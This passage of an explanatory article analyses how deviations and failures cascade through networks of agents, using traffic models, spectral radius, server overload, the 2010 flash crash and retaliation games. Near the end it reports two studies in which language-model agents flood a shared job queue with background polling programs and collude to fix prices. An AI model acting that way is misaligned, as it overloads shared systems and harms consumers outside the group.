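Its solutions die out for any positive $a$ and $V'$, a property Korbmacher and colleagues call local stability. In the worked example, the car's deviation shrinks to about a third of its size every 2 seconds, overshooting a little as it settles.

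The test misses the problem because few cars in the line follow a leader with a constant speed. Each car behaves much like a child's swing, which comes to rest if left alone but goes high if pushed gently at the right rhythm. The car would settle by itself, but the car ahead keeps changing speed. If the rhythm of those changes is close to the car's own, its speed varies more than that of the car ahead, and it passes this larger ripple to the next car.

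Wilson and Ward (2010), in *Car-following models*, classify string instability by where the disturbance grows. In convective instability, the traffic carries the growing disturbance away, so an observer at a fixed point sees a wave pass and calm return. In absolute instability, the disturbance also grows where it began. The type of instability affects where a designer should look for problems, because with convective growth the agent that caused the disturbance may be the first to look normal again.

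Overshoot in a single car can warn of instability in the line, but it doesn't prove it. Korbmacher and colleagues show that in the optimal velocity model, a car returns to its place without overshooting if the time gap is at least four times the adjustment time, while a gap of twice the adjustment time is enough for string stability. The car with $a = 2$ and $V' = 0.8$ lies between these limits, so it overshoots slightly even though the line is stable. The reliable test is to vary the leader's speed rhythmically and compare the size of the speed variations in the leader and the follower.

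### From a line to any network

In most networks an agent receives messages from several others, and its own output may come back to it later. One gain per agent is then not enough, and the calculation needs a gain for each link. Let $x(t)$ be the list of all the agents' deviations at step $t$, and let $W$ be a table in which the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the gain from agent $j$ to agent $i$. At each step, every agent multiplies the deviations it receives by the gains on those links and adds up the results:

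$$x(t+1) = W x(t)$$

After $n$ steps the deviations are $W^n x(0)$. Whether they grow in the long run depends on the spectral radius of $W$, written $\rho(W)$. Some patterns of deviation across the agents change only in size from one step to the next, and the spectral radius is the largest factor by which any of them grows or shrinks per step. (The full definition, the largest absolute value of an eigenvalue, also covers patterns that rotate among the agents.) If the spectral radius is 1.2, a deviation that contains any trace of the fastest-growing pattern eventually grows by 20% per step while the gains stay the same. If it is below 1, every deviation eventually dies out.

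If two agents revise each other's work with gains of 0.9 and 1.2, a deviation shrinks by 10% at one and grows by 20% at the other, so each round trip multiplies it by 1.08. The spectral radius is the square root of that, about 1.04 per message. The deviation more than doubles after 10 round trips and reaches 47 times its original size after 50. It grows even though one agent reduces it. Lowering the higher gain to 1.1 would make it fade, because each round trip would then multiply it by 0.99.

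The number of connections matters, as in the layered network described earlier. If four agents all read one another's output and each link passes on 40% of a deviation, a shared deviation grows by 20% a round. With three agents, it would shrink by 20%. Xie and colleagues arrive at a similar rule for errors among language-model agents: an error spreads at first if the rate at which agents adopt it times the spectral radius of the connection pattern exceeds the rate at which they drop it.

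So far the deviation has entered only once. *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (2026) proves that if agents also add new errors at every step, the total deviation stays finite when the spectral radius is below 1. It can still be large. If a pattern shrinks by only 1% per step, a constant error added at every step builds up to 100 times its size.

### Networks without loops

The spectral radius describes the long run, and some networks do not have one. Suppose that three agents work in a row, each with a gain of 1.3, and nothing returns to an earlier agent. A deviation of 1 reaches the first agent, which passes on 1.3. The next agent passes on 1.69, and the last produces 2.2. Then the work is finished. The table of links is

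$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 1.3 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1.3 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

and its spectral radius is zero, because after three steps no deviation is left in the system. The number would still be zero if each gain were 10 and the final error 1,000 times the original. It correctly predicts that the disturbance will end, but it is useless for judging the final answer.

The right measure here is the sum over paths. For every route from the place where the deviation enters to the final output, multiply the gains along the route, then add the products. Suppose a planner sends its output to two researchers, who both report to a writer, and every link has a gain of 0.9. Each route multiplies a deviation in the planner's output by 0.81, and together they multiply it by 1.62. If the writer also reads the plan directly, with a gain of 0.4, the total is 2.02. The final error is twice the original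 even though every single link reduces it. (The sum assumes that the contributions push in the same direction. Where they partly cancel, it overstates the result.)

In matrix form the sum is

$$S = I + W + W^2 + \dots + W^L$$

where $L$ is the number of links in the longest path. Each power of $W$ collects the paths of one length, and $I$ stands for the agent's own deviation before any message is sent. Yu and colleagues use this sum to combine the gains they fitted to language-model agents. Their method also handles feedback, provided the number of rounds is fixed. Each call to an agent becomes a separate point in the network, so two agents that revise a text three times each become a line of six steps without a loop. Yu and colleagues stress that the calculation needs no assumption about stability in the long run.

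The loop with gains of 0.9 and 1.2 is therefore more dangerous than the row of three agents only if it runs long enough. After three round trips it has multiplied a deviation by 1.26, much less than the row's 2.2. A designer who knows when the work will stop should sum over paths. If the agents run indefinitely, the spectral radius has to be below 1, and even then the deviation may become too large before it fades.

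Several kinds of network show this temporary growth. *Transients in the Synchronization of Oscillator Arrays* (Cantos and Veerman, 2013) studies lines of vehicles in which each vehicle responds to the ones ahead and behind. If each vehicle gives those two unequal weight, every line eventually settles, but the largest displacement of the last vehicle grows exponentially with the number of vehicles. With equal weights, it grows at most in proportion to that number. For some unequal weights, however, the settling rate calculated from the eigenvalues stays above a fixed minimum however long the line is, while for equal weights it falls towards zero, so comparing eigenvalues alone would wrongly favour the unequal weights.

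Asllani, Lambiotte and Carletti (2018), in *Structure and dynamical behaviour of non-normal networks*, found that the structure behind temporary growth is widespread in real networks, including food webs, email traffic and citations. It is strongest in networks that have no loops and in which influence runs down a hierarchy. They also warn that in such networks a small error in the strength of one link can change the eigenvalues greatly. For example, a row of 20 agents with a gain of 1.3 each has a spectral radius of zero. But the last agent might also influence the first, perhaps through a log file that the first happens to read. If that link passes on only 1% of a deviation, a trip around the whole loop multiplies the deviation by 1.46, and the spectral radius rises above 1.

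### Evidence from language-model agents

In two experiments, the spectral radius was misleading for chains of language-model agents, for different reasons. *Contagion Networks* (2026) measured how an evaluator's preferences spread from agent to agent. The spectral radius was about 1.002 for a chain and 1.402 for a group in which every agent was connected to every other. In that study's table, a value of 1 means that the agents' effects on one another cancel out. The chain's value suggests that a preference would persist, but the chain suppressed it. The product of the gains along the path, which the paper also defines, is a better guide for chains.

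Parks and Alharthi (2026), in *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning*, had agents built on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, update a record 12 times by fixed rules. They compared three arrangements: a chain, in which one agent made each update; a star, in which four agents proposed each update and a judge combined their proposals; and a mesh, in which four agents criticised one another's proposals before a vote. The chain had the lowest spectral radius, as they measured it, but the largest accumulated error, averaging 2,094 over 100 trials, compared with 1,241 for the mesh and 1,184 for the star.

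Parks and Alharthi attribute this to the new mistakes each agent makes, which the spectral radius does not measure. The average of four independent mistakes is typically half the size of one, so the chain should accumulate twice as much error as the star or mesh. It actually accumulated about 1.7 to 1.8 times as much. When they instead planted a change of 15 in the record, the chain's final result moved about as much as the mesh's and only about half as much as the star's. The chain therefore passed on a planted error no more strongly than the other two, but it accumulated more error from its own agents' mistakes, which must be calculated separately.

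Parks and Alharthi acknowledge that their study is small, with one model, one task and three topologies. They computed the spectral radius from the pattern of connections, using standard weights instead of measured gains. A designer can do this before running the system, but the result doesn't depend on how careful each agent is.

### What the linear calculation leaves out

All these formulas assume that doubling a deviation doubles its effect. This holds for small deviations, so the formulas show whether a disturbance begins to grow but not how large it becomes. In the worked example, the ripple would reach 100 km/h after about 61 cars and 200 km/h nine cars later, which is impossible because a car cannot slow below a standstill. To follow a disturbance beyond its early growth, researchers keep the full curve $V$ and solve the equations numerically. *Exciting traffic jams* (Orosz, Wilson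 and colleagues, 2009) does this for drivers with a reaction delay.

A system that is stable according to a linear calculation can still break under a larger push. In the model fitted to the Japanese motorway, traffic with cars 35 m apart is stable. If a lorry cuts in and leaves one driver with only 25 m, that driver is on the steepest part of the curve, and the slope at 35 m no longer describes the response. This is the same metastability seen in traffic on the circular track. Temporary growth makes the problem worse, because a disturbance that would have faded by itself can first grow enough to push a nonlinear system into a different state, as Asllani and colleagues show in a simulation.

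Thresholds are harder still to analyze, because the slope may not show that one is near. The servers' gain, for example, stays near zero until their spare capacity runs out. Even the limits on a car's acceleration cause difficulty because, as Tordeux and colleagues note, the rule has a corner where the limit begins, so it has no slope there for the analysis to use.

The calculation also assumes that the agents' rules do not change. $W$ is a fixed table, but people and programs learn, take offence, or receive new instructions. In the two-agent loop, an update that raised one gain from 1.1 to 1.2 would make a fading deviation grow, while a calculation using the earlier gains would wrongly show it fading.

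Human drivers may not follow a fixed rule even in ordinary driving. In an experiment with a line of 25 cars in Hefei, China, reported in *Common feature of concave growth pattern of oscillations* (2016), the gaps varied considerably even when the car ahead held an almost constant speed, and the same average speed occurred with quite different average gaps. This is hard to reconcile with a model in which each gap has one target speed. *On the role of speed adaptation and spacing indifference in traffic instability* (2016) suggests that drivers ignore changes in the gap within a certain range and match the speed of the car ahead, apart from random variations. Inside that range the slope $V'$ is zero, so the optimal velocity condition is of little use for analyzing the ripples.

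## Checking for overload: failures that push their load onto others

A server's gain stays near zero until its spare capacity runs out, so a system can pass every test of gain and still collapse after a single failure. To check for overload, a designer has to work out what happens when an agent fails and its work moves to the others.

Suppose ten servers share requests equally and each can handle 100 a second. At 85% use, they handle 850 requests a second in total. If one fails, the other nine take 94.4 each and keep running. At 91% use, the total is 910, so the other nine would have to take 101.1 each, which is more than they can handle, and all nine fail. The limit is 90% because nine servers at full capacity handle 900 requests a second, the same as ten at 90%. In general, a group of $n$ equal servers survives the loss of $k$ of them only if use before the loss is no higher than $1 - k/n$.

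Absorbing a failure uses up headroom. In the group that started at 85%, a second loss would leave eight servers with 106 requests each, so the group is in danger until somebody repairs the first server. To survive two losses in a row, it would have to start at 80% or below.

Averages can also hide a weak server. Suppose one of the ten can handle only 92 requests a second. It copes with 85, but when another server fails, its share rises to 94.4 and it fails too. The remaining eight then face 106 each, and the whole group fails even though its average load had looked safe.

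*Attack vulnerability of power systems under an equal load redistribution model* (2018) applies the same equal sharing to power lines with different loads and capacities, and examines which lines an attacker should disable. Attacks generally did the most damage when they targeted lines with the largest product of load and free capacity. Losing such a line shifts its load onto the other lines and removes free capacity that could have absorbed load from later failures. By this measure, losing a line that carries 50 units out of a capacity of 100 (a product of 2,500) is worse than losing one that carries 90 out of 100 (a product of 900).

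### When some agents carry far more than others

In many networks, a failed agent's work goes to whichever agents lie on the next-best route. *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks* (Motter and Lai, 2002) models this with a network in which, at each time step, every pair of agents exchanges one unit of data or energy along the shortest path between them. An agent's load is the number of shortest paths that run through it, and its capacity is $1 + \alpha$ times its load in the intact network. With $\alpha = 0.2$, every agent can carry 20% more than its initial load. When an agent fails, its paths move to other agents. Any agent pushed over its capacity then fails permanently, and the paths move again.

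Giving every agent the same percentage of headroom protects the system poorly when loads are unequal. Suppose that two groups of agents communicate through two go-betweens, one carrying 90 messages a minute and the other 10. With 20% headroom, they can carry 108 and 12 messages a minute. The larger one can therefore take all 100 messages if the smaller one fails. But if the larger one fails, all 100 go to an agent that can carry only 12, and the two groups lose contact.

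Motter and Lai simulated networks of about 5,000 agents, where a few agents had very many links and most had few. Losing a random agent usually did little harm. But when each agent had 20% headroom above its normal load, removing the most heavily loaded agent shut down or disconnected more than 3,000 others. Even with 100% headroom, removing it shrank the largest connected part of the network by more than 20%. In a network where every agent had exactly three links, no cascade occurred even with 5% headroom. Large cascades occurred only when load was very unevenly distributed and one of the most loaded agents was lost.

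To find the agents whose failure would overload others, a designer of a network of language-model agents should use message logs to measure how much work passes through each agent. The number of links an agent has is not a reliable guide. Stations in the power grid of the western United States have fairly similar numbers of links, and in the model, removing the best-connected station did not cause a large cascade. Removing one of the most heavily loaded stations cut the largest connected part of the grid to less than half its original size, even when every station could carry twice its normal load.

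The next failure may also be far from the first. *Nonlocal effects and counter measures in cascading failures* (2015) ran a version of the model on a map of the British high-voltage grid and found that a broken line overloaded distant ones. An operator watching only the neighbours of the broken line would have missed these overloads.

The model has no operators who reroute traffic or cut demand, so its percentages are not forecasts for real grids. The 2025 review *Robustness and resilience of complex networks* still reports the model's main result, that losing one heavily loaded agent can crash an uneven network when capacities are too small. The review adds that losing enough randomly chosen agents can make a network collapse abruptly.

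### Why a single failure needs agents with few neighbours

In 2002, Duncan Watts proposed a simpler model in which an agent fails once a large enough share of its neighbours has failed. *Cascades on a class of clustered random networks* (2010) sets out the assumptions: each agent has a fixed threshold, all agents update at the same time, and an agent that has failed never recovers. Watts wanted to explain fads and rumours, but his rule also suits an agent that can work without some of its inputs. It also describes the first step of load sharing when all agents have the same load and the same number of neighbours. If an agent with five neighbours fails and divides its work equally among them, each receives 20% extra, which overloads an agent with 18% headroom. With six neighbours, each would receive 16.7% extra and could handle it.

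With a threshold of 18%, an agent with five neighbours fails as soon as one of them does, since one in five is 20%. An agent with six neighbours does not fail until two of them have. *Local cascades induced global contagion* gives Watts's terms, in which an agent is vulnerable if one failed neighbour is enough to make it fail, and stable if it takes more. For a threshold $\phi$, the vulnerable agents are those with at most $1/\phi$ neighbours.

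In a large network with sparse, random links, two neighbours of a failed agent rarely share another neighbour. Early in a cascade, almost no agent has two failed neighbours, so stable agents survive and the failure can spread only through vulnerable ones. If the vulnerable agents form small, separate clusters, the cascade soon ends. But some networks have what *On Watts' Cascade Model with Random Link Weights* (2012) calls a giant vulnerable cluster, which contains a sizeable fraction of the network. One failure can spread through the whole cluster, and many stable agents then fail too because they have several failed neighbours.

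*Contagion on complex networks with persuasion* gives the condition for the boundary between the two outcomes. Rearranged, it is

$$\frac{1}{z}\sum_k k(k-1)\,\rho(k)\,P(k) = 1$$

Here $P(k)$ is the share of agents with $k$ neighbours, $\rho(k)$ is the share of those agents that are vulnerable, and $z$ is the average number of neighbours. The left side is the factor that multiplies the number of new failures at each early step, so it works like gain. For random links and a threshold of 18%, it is about 1.9 when agents have three neighbours on average, 0.9 when they have six and 0.3 when they have eight. A single failure can cause a large cascade only if the average is between about 1 and 5.8. Below this range the network is in fragments, and above it too few agents are vulnerable.

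Extra links therefore protect agents that fail by threshold, but they make copied errors spread further. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) draws a similar contrast between threshold cascades and disease. In the simplest case, both have a critical value of one divided by the average number of neighbours. A disease spreads widely when its infection rate is above that value, but a threshold cascade spreads widely when the threshold is below it. Before adding connections to make a network safer, a designer needs to know whether its agents fail by threshold or by copying errors.

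*A Dynamic Model of Cascades on Random Networks with a Threshold Rule* (2009) simulated networks of 10,000 agents and found occasional cascades well beyond the upper limit of 5.8, where the theory allows none, because failures could spread from one vulnerable cluster to another. Variation in the agents' thresholds further widens the range in which cascades can occur. If enough agents fail at the start, a large cascade occurs whatever the threshold is, so a common cause that disables several agents can set off a cascade in a network that would survive any single failure.

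### Two networks that depend on each other

A power station needs computers to control it, and the computers need electricity. According to *A Survey of Interdependency Models for Critical Infrastructure Networks* (2017), Italy's 2003 blackout motivated Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues to model such pairs in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2009). The same dependence arises if AI agents need a message service to do their work and the service needs those agents to keep it running.

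The model has two networks of equal size with random links. Each agent is paired with one agent in the other network, and the two depend on each other. An agent works only if its partner works and it belongs to the main connected part of its own network. When some agents in the first network fail, their partners fail too. Those failures cut other agents off from the main part of the second network, so their partners in the first network also fail. Failures keep passing between the networks until no more agents fail.

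Buldyrev and colleagues found that both networks collapse completely if agents have fewer than about 2.45 links on average, whereas a single network needs an average of only 1 to keep a main connected part. Their equations also show that the collapse is abrupt. If agents have four links on average, both networks collapse once the initial failure reaches about 39% of one network. When 30% fails, the back-and-forth failures still leave about 56% of each network working. When 40% fails, nothing is left in either network, although a single network with the same links would still have 53% of its agents working.

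Hubs also protect a pair of interdependent networks less than they protect a single network. When agents fail at random in a single network, hubs usually survive and hold the rest together. In a pair, a hub may depend on a partner with only one or two links. A small amount of damage can cut off that partner, and the hub then fails too. For the same average number of links per agent, a pair is therefore more fragile when its links are distributed more unevenly.

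Strict one-to-one dependence is a severe assumption, since designers can give a critical agent a backup partner or a battery. For a designer, the most useful part of the result is the method of following dependencies in both directions until nothing more fails. In the case where everything collapsed, checking each network separately would have shown more than half of the agents still working.

### Overload that continues after its cause has gone

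In the cases so far, the agents that failed stayed broken. A system can also stay down when all its parts work, because clients respond to the overload in ways that prolong it. In *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems*, Bronson and colleagues (2021) call these failures metastable. Physicists use the same word for free-flowing traffic that keeps moving after a driver taps the brake but jams after a hard stop.

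Charapko (2024) describes an example service that can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 750. A brief spike takes the load over 1,000. After the spike ends, the service stays overloaded until operators cut the normal load to below 500.

Charapko's numbers fit a service whose clients retry once. During the spike, unanswered requests pile up in a queue until answers take longer than clients will wait. The clients give up and send their requests again. The service still works at full speed, but on requests whose senders have already given up. After the spike, the normal 750 requests a second are still each sent twice, for a total of 1,500 a second, so the queue never clears. If the normal load were below 500 requests a second, even double the traffic would fit within the capacity, and the queue could shrink.

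This service could consist of the ten servers with a capacity of 100 each. At 75% use, it easily passes the test of losing one server, since the other nine would be 83% busy. But it can still get stuck in overload after a spike. If every request may arrive twice, the group can recover unaided only when the load is at most 50% of its capacity, or 45% with one server down. A designer who allows retries therefore needs to calculate both the highest load at which the system can survive a failure and the lower load at which it can recover from an overload.

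Commenting on Bronson and colleagues' paper, Brooker (2021) highlights their argument that the feedback loop, rather than the trigger, is the root cause of such a failure. If investigators remove only the trigger, the system remains exposed to the next one. Brooker also thinks the paper overstates its novelty, since people in control engineering, health care and operations research already know similar problems well.

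In a presentation of *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022), Huang (2022) reports finding 21 metastable failures among over 600 public incident reports. The failures most commonly lasted 4 to 10 hours, and retries sustained more than half of them. Engineers' errors, such as a faulty configuration, triggered about 45%, and load spikes about 35%. The sample is small and companies choose which incidents to publish, so these figures are weak evidence of how often such failures happen. But the cases do show that the mechanism causes long outages at large cloud providers.

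Predicting when a service is vulnerable is harder than the arithmetic above suggests, because queues and waiting times change from second to second. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining queueing formulas with simulations and tests on an imitation of the service.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

A financial market has a similar limit on what it can absorb. Sellers and buyers rarely arrive at the same moment, so intermediaries buy from sellers and resell to buyers, often within seconds. Their headroom is the amount they are willing to hold until they can resell it, and on 6 May 2010 one large sale exceeded that amount.

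The official account is the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, released in September 2010 by staff of the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes it at length and adds an analysis of the trades of more than 15,000 accounts.

Prices had been unusually volatile that day, and buyers were becoming scarce. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures that follow the S&P 500 share index. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion, and the company was selling them to protect itself against a fall in the shares it held. Its algorithm was set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, without regard to price or time.

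Intermediaries absorbed the first sales. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the 16 most active, which they call high-frequency traders, together never held more than about 4,000 contracts on that day or the three days before. All the intermediaries combined never held more than 6,000, equal to 8% of the order.

As the high-frequency traders reached their limits, they began to sell too. According to the report passage reprinted by Mother Jones (2010), they passed the same contracts rapidly back and forth, creating a "hot-potato" effect on volume. The fund's selling algorithm set its pace by volume, so for every 1,000 contracts traded this way, it aimed to sell another 90. The volume gave a false impression of demand, because the traders wanted to get rid of what they had just bought.

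From 2:41 to 2:45:27, the price of the E-mini fell by more than 5%. In the 13 minutes to 2:45, the algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts. Over the same period, all the traders reducing their positions for longer than a few minutes, including the fund, sold more than 80,000, while those increasing their positions for that long bought about 50,000. The difference of 30,000 was five times the most that the intermediaries held at any point. By 2:45:28, depth, the number of contracts that waiting buyers are prepared to take, had fallen below 1,050, less than 1% of its level that morning.

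Some of the load had moved to another market by then. Traders who look for price differences bought the cheap E-minis and sold the matching shares and funds, driving their prices down as well. Kirilenko and colleagues found that a category that includes these traders took on most of the imbalance.

At 2:45:28 the exchange automatically paused E-mini trading for five seconds, and prices stabilised when trading resumed. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, credits the pause with the recovery. Many shares kept falling, partly because small investors had left standing orders to sell if the price dropped to a set level. Between 2:40 and 3:00, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels. By 3:08 the E-mini had almost returned to its level before the drop.

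### How much did the one order cause?

FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* reports that some 250 firms traded E-minis between 2 and 3 p.m., and that the regulators highlighted one that only sold from 2:32 to 2:51. The start time matches the fund's order. By Kirilenko and colleagues' volume figures, the whole order was less than 2% of the contracts traded that day, but the market had to absorb 35,000 of its contracts in 13 minutes, with very few buyers left at the end. Without those 35,000, the other longer-term sellers would have sold about 45,000 contracts, fewer than the 50,000 that buyers took. This assumes that everyone else would have behaved the same, which is doubtful, since falling prices probably attracted some buyers and frightened some traders into selling.

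The data company Nanex argued that the fund never placed orders that would execute immediately and only waited for others to buy. But Kirilenko and colleagues cite a study by Menkveld and Yueshen of the fund's actual trades, which found that half of its orders were market orders, which sell at once at the best available price. The study also suggests that the usual link between the prices of the E-mini and a fund tracking the same index may have broken down, so how the two markets were connected could be part of the explanation.

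Chilton (2010), then a CFTC commissioner, said in *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit". He stressed that worrying economic news from Europe had unsettled markets all day and that sellers were already having trouble finding buyers before the order arrived.

Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders' holdings followed price changes in the same way during the crash as on the three days before. But these traders could still have worsened the crash without changing their strategy, and they sold about 2,000 contracts aggressively just before the pause, while prices were dropping sharply. The study and the official report are not fully independent, because Kirilenko had worked at the CFTC and the regulators drew on an early version of the study.

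The order probably triggered the crash, and it could do so because the market lacked depth. It is unclear from the evidence whether another large sale that afternoon would have done the same. For a designer, the clearest lesson comes from the algorithm's rule, which measured how much the market was trading but not how much more selling it could absorb.

### Agents that flood a shared queue

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), the August study that 冷眸 summarised, also describes an overload among language-model agents. The agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited bandwidth. When they had no other way to coordinate, they set up background programs that repeatedly submitted their jobs to the system, up to 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million job requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs, about one per 20,500 requests.

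The result resembles a metastable failure, because an agent whose job is refused has a reason to ask more often, and its extra requests make refusals more likely for everyone. But Anthropic gives it as an example of conformity among similar agents, each of which may have chosen rapid polling independently. If so, no single agent's deviation brought the system down, and the flood of requests was closer to a common-cause failure than to a cascade.

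The published results do not show which of the two explanations is right. Anthropic does not report how many agents took part, how many jobs the system could have accepted without the flood, or whether the agents polled faster as refusals increased. It would help to rerun the test with one agent polling rapidly and the others starting at a slow, fixed rate. If the others speed up after their jobs are refused, the overload spreads from agent to agent. If they all switch to rapid polling before any job is refused, their similarity is the better explanation, and isolating the first agent to flood the queue would help very little.

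## Checking for retaliation: one defection that ends cooperation

A group of agents can have plenty of spare capacity and still fail because its members stop cooperating. Suppose two agents check each other's work. Checking carefully takes effort, so each agent would rather skip its own check and still benefit from the other's. Each gets a payoff of 3 if both check and 1 if both skip. If only one skips, it gets 5 and the other gets 0.

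This is a prisoner's dilemma. The name comes from a story, told in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, in which a prosecutor offers two suspects a deal that makes each better off confessing, whatever the other does. Here, an agent that skips the check (defects) gets 5 instead of 3 if its partner checks (cooperates), and 1 instead of 0 if its partner skips. If they meet only once, self-interested agents both defect and get 1 each, although they could each have had 3 by cooperating.

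If two agents meet repeatedly, each can make its cooperation depend on what the other has done. The best-known such rule is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other agent's previous move. Two tit-for-tat agents that never make mistakes each get a payoff of 3 in every round.

### One mistake between two agents

Suppose agent A defects by mistake in round 2.

| Round | A | B | A's payoff | B's payoff |
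|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperates | cooperates | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | defects by mistake | cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | cooperates | defects | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | defects | cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | cooperates | defects | 0 | 5 |

The two agents now take turns defecting, and each averages 2.5 per round. The same happens if A cooperates but B wrongly believes A defected. Tit-for-tat returns one defection for each one it receives, a gain of exactly 1, so the effect of the original mistake never fades.

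A further mistake can make things better or worse. If the agent whose turn it is to defect cooperates by mistake, both go back to cooperating. If the other agent defects by mistake, both defect from then on and get 1 each, until yet another mistake starts the alternation again. Either agent's mistake can end mutual cooperation, but only one agent's mistake can restore it, so in the long run the pair spends twice as much time alternating as cooperating. By the same reasoning, it spends twice as much time alternating as in mutual defection. The long-run average is therefore

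$$\tfrac{1}{4}(3) + \tfrac{1}{2}(2.5) + \tfrac{1}{4}(1) = 2.25$$

Two agents that chose their moves by tossing coins would do equally well.

Making mistakes rarer only delays the decline. If 1% of moves are mistakes, the expected payoff falls to about 2.8 after 20 rounds, 2.6 after 50 and 2.4 after 100. At 0.1% the decline takes ten times as long, but it still ends at 2.25. A short test of two such agents could therefore miss the decline.

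### Forgiving some defections

The usual remedy is to leave some defections unpunished. In 1992 Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund studied generous tit-for-tat, which always cooperates after the partner cooperates and sometimes after the partner defects. For payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, it forgives a defection with a probability of one third.

An agent that retaliates only two times in three has an average gain of two thirds. One mistake then leads to two further defections on average, after which both agents cooperate again. If 1% of moves are mistakes, two such agents average about 2.97 per round in the long run.

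Forgiving more often would end quarrels sooner, but it would also make defection profitable. Call the probability of forgiveness $q$. A partner that defects once gains 2 points in that round. If it then cooperates, retaliation costs it 3 points in the next round, with probability $1-q$. Defecting therefore pays if

$$2 > 3(1-q)$$

which means if $q$ is above one third. (This assumes that later rounds matter as much as the present one.) Suppose an agent forgives half of all defections. A partner that defects in every other round gets 5 and then 1.5 on average, or 3.25 per round, which is more than the 3 it would get by cooperating. The forgiving agent gets only 2.

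Even the right amount of forgiveness makes an agent easier to exploit. An agent that always defects gets 1 per round after the first against strict tit-for-tat but 2.33 against the generous version, while the generous agent gets 0.67 instead of 1. The defector would still do better by cooperating, so self-interest should discourage constant defection, but that doesn't deter an attacker who only wants to do damage.

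The limit of one third also depends on the payoffs. If defecting alone paid 4 instead of 5, an agent could safely forgive up to two thirds of defections. Designers seldom know the payoffs of real agents this precisely, so they should treat any calculated rate as a starting point for tests.

### One defection among a hundred agents

In a larger group, retaliation can hit agents that had nothing to do with the original defection. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) shows that a group whose members keep changing partners can sustain cooperation even if each member knows only its own experience.

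Pei's *Lecture 16* (2023) describes a rule under which one defection can end cooperation. Players are paired at random each round to play the prisoner's dilemma, without knowing who their partner is or what happens in other pairs. Each player cooperates until someone defects in one of its matches, then defects against everyone from then on. The player who defected first also keeps defecting.

Suppose one of 100 players defects. If $k$ players are defecting, each of them meets a cooperator with probability $(100-k)/99$ and turns that player into a defector too. The expected number in the next round is

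$$k + \frac{k(100-k)}{99}$$

At first the number of defectors roughly doubles every round. About 15 players are defecting after four rounds, 49 after six and 93 after eight. After ten rounds, almost nobody cooperates, and payoffs have fallen from 3 to 1. These figures are averages, so individual cases vary a little. A larger group offers little protection, because with 1,000 players the collapse takes only three or four rounds longer.

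The number of defectors grows because players who start defecting never return to cooperating. If each player instead copied what its latest partner had done, the original defector would go back to cooperating after one round and its partner would defect once. The defection would pass from player to player without multiplying.

Under the unforgiving rule, even rare mistakes can end cooperation, which Pei calls "very fragile". If one move in 10,000 is a mistake, 100 players make a mistake about once every 100 rounds, so cooperation that has lasted for 100 rounds can be gone ten rounds later.

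### Why the threat of collapse sustains cooperation

The fragility of cooperation under Kandori's rule also deters players from defecting. Since players are anonymous, nobody can single out the defector for punishment. A player who defects suffers only because the defection spreads through the group and eventually leads others to defect against them.

With the payoffs used here, a player who starts defecting among 100 cooperators, and keeps defecting, builds up a lead of 10 points over about seven rounds. By then most of the others are defecting too, and the player soon earns 2 points a round less than it would have if everyone had kept cooperating. The lead is gone by the thirteenth round, and the losses continue until the game ends. If each round has more than about an 89% chance of being followed by another, a player who starts defecting can expect to lose more than it gains. So nobody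 starts, and cooperation lasts as long as nobody makes a mistake.

A milder rule would deter defection much less. If players only copied their latest partner, the defection would pass from player to player, with a 1 in 99 chance each round of reaching the one who started it.

The threat also has to be credible, and Pei points out that it may not be. A player who meets the first defector knows that hardly anyone else is defecting yet. That player could keep cooperating to slow the collapse and benefit from the remaining cooperation for longer. If players would not retaliate, the threat does not deter anyone. Kandori's result avoids this problem by assuming that a player who cooperates with a defector loses a lot. In the example the loss is only one point, the difference between 0 and 1, and Pei notes that in a large group it would have to be implausibly large.

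Retaliation sometimes brings no immediate benefit. *Enforcing social norms* (Deb and González-Díaz, 2019) looks at anonymous dealings beyond the prisoner's dilemma. When one seller has cheated a buyer, the next seller is probably honest, so a buyer who refuses to deal with that seller only loses a good trade. In the paper's solution, as Pei describes it, buyers wait through a long opening phase before punishing anyone. By the end of that phase, a cheated buyer has reason to believe that many sellers are cheating, so refusing to trust them is worthwhile. A designer who relies on agents to punish one another should therefore check that an agent has a reason to punish when it is supposed to.

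Fear of retaliation may also sustain cooperation that nobody outside the group wants. In its August 2026 experiments, Anthropic had three to eight language-model agents sell goods with identical wholesale costs, each trying to maximise its own profit. Given a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round, and one of them warned that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". Without a private channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny through a public list. The warning suggests that the agents expected price cuts to set off more price cuts, but the experiment did not show that this was why prices stayed up.

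### A signal to start again

Kandori's players never go back to cooperating. In 1994 the economist Glenn Ellison proposed a way for them to resume cooperating together, and Pei explains it in detail. After every round, all the players see the same random number. If it is above a fixed threshold, everyone cooperates in the next round, whatever has happened before; otherwise, those who were defecting continue.

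The threshold must keep restarts infrequent enough that the punishment lasts long enough to deter defection. But rarer restarts also give a player who has just met a defector more reason to keep cooperating instead of punishing, because slowing a long collapse is worth more than slowing a short one. Ellison proved that some threshold meets both requirements if players are patient enough, whatever the exact payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma.

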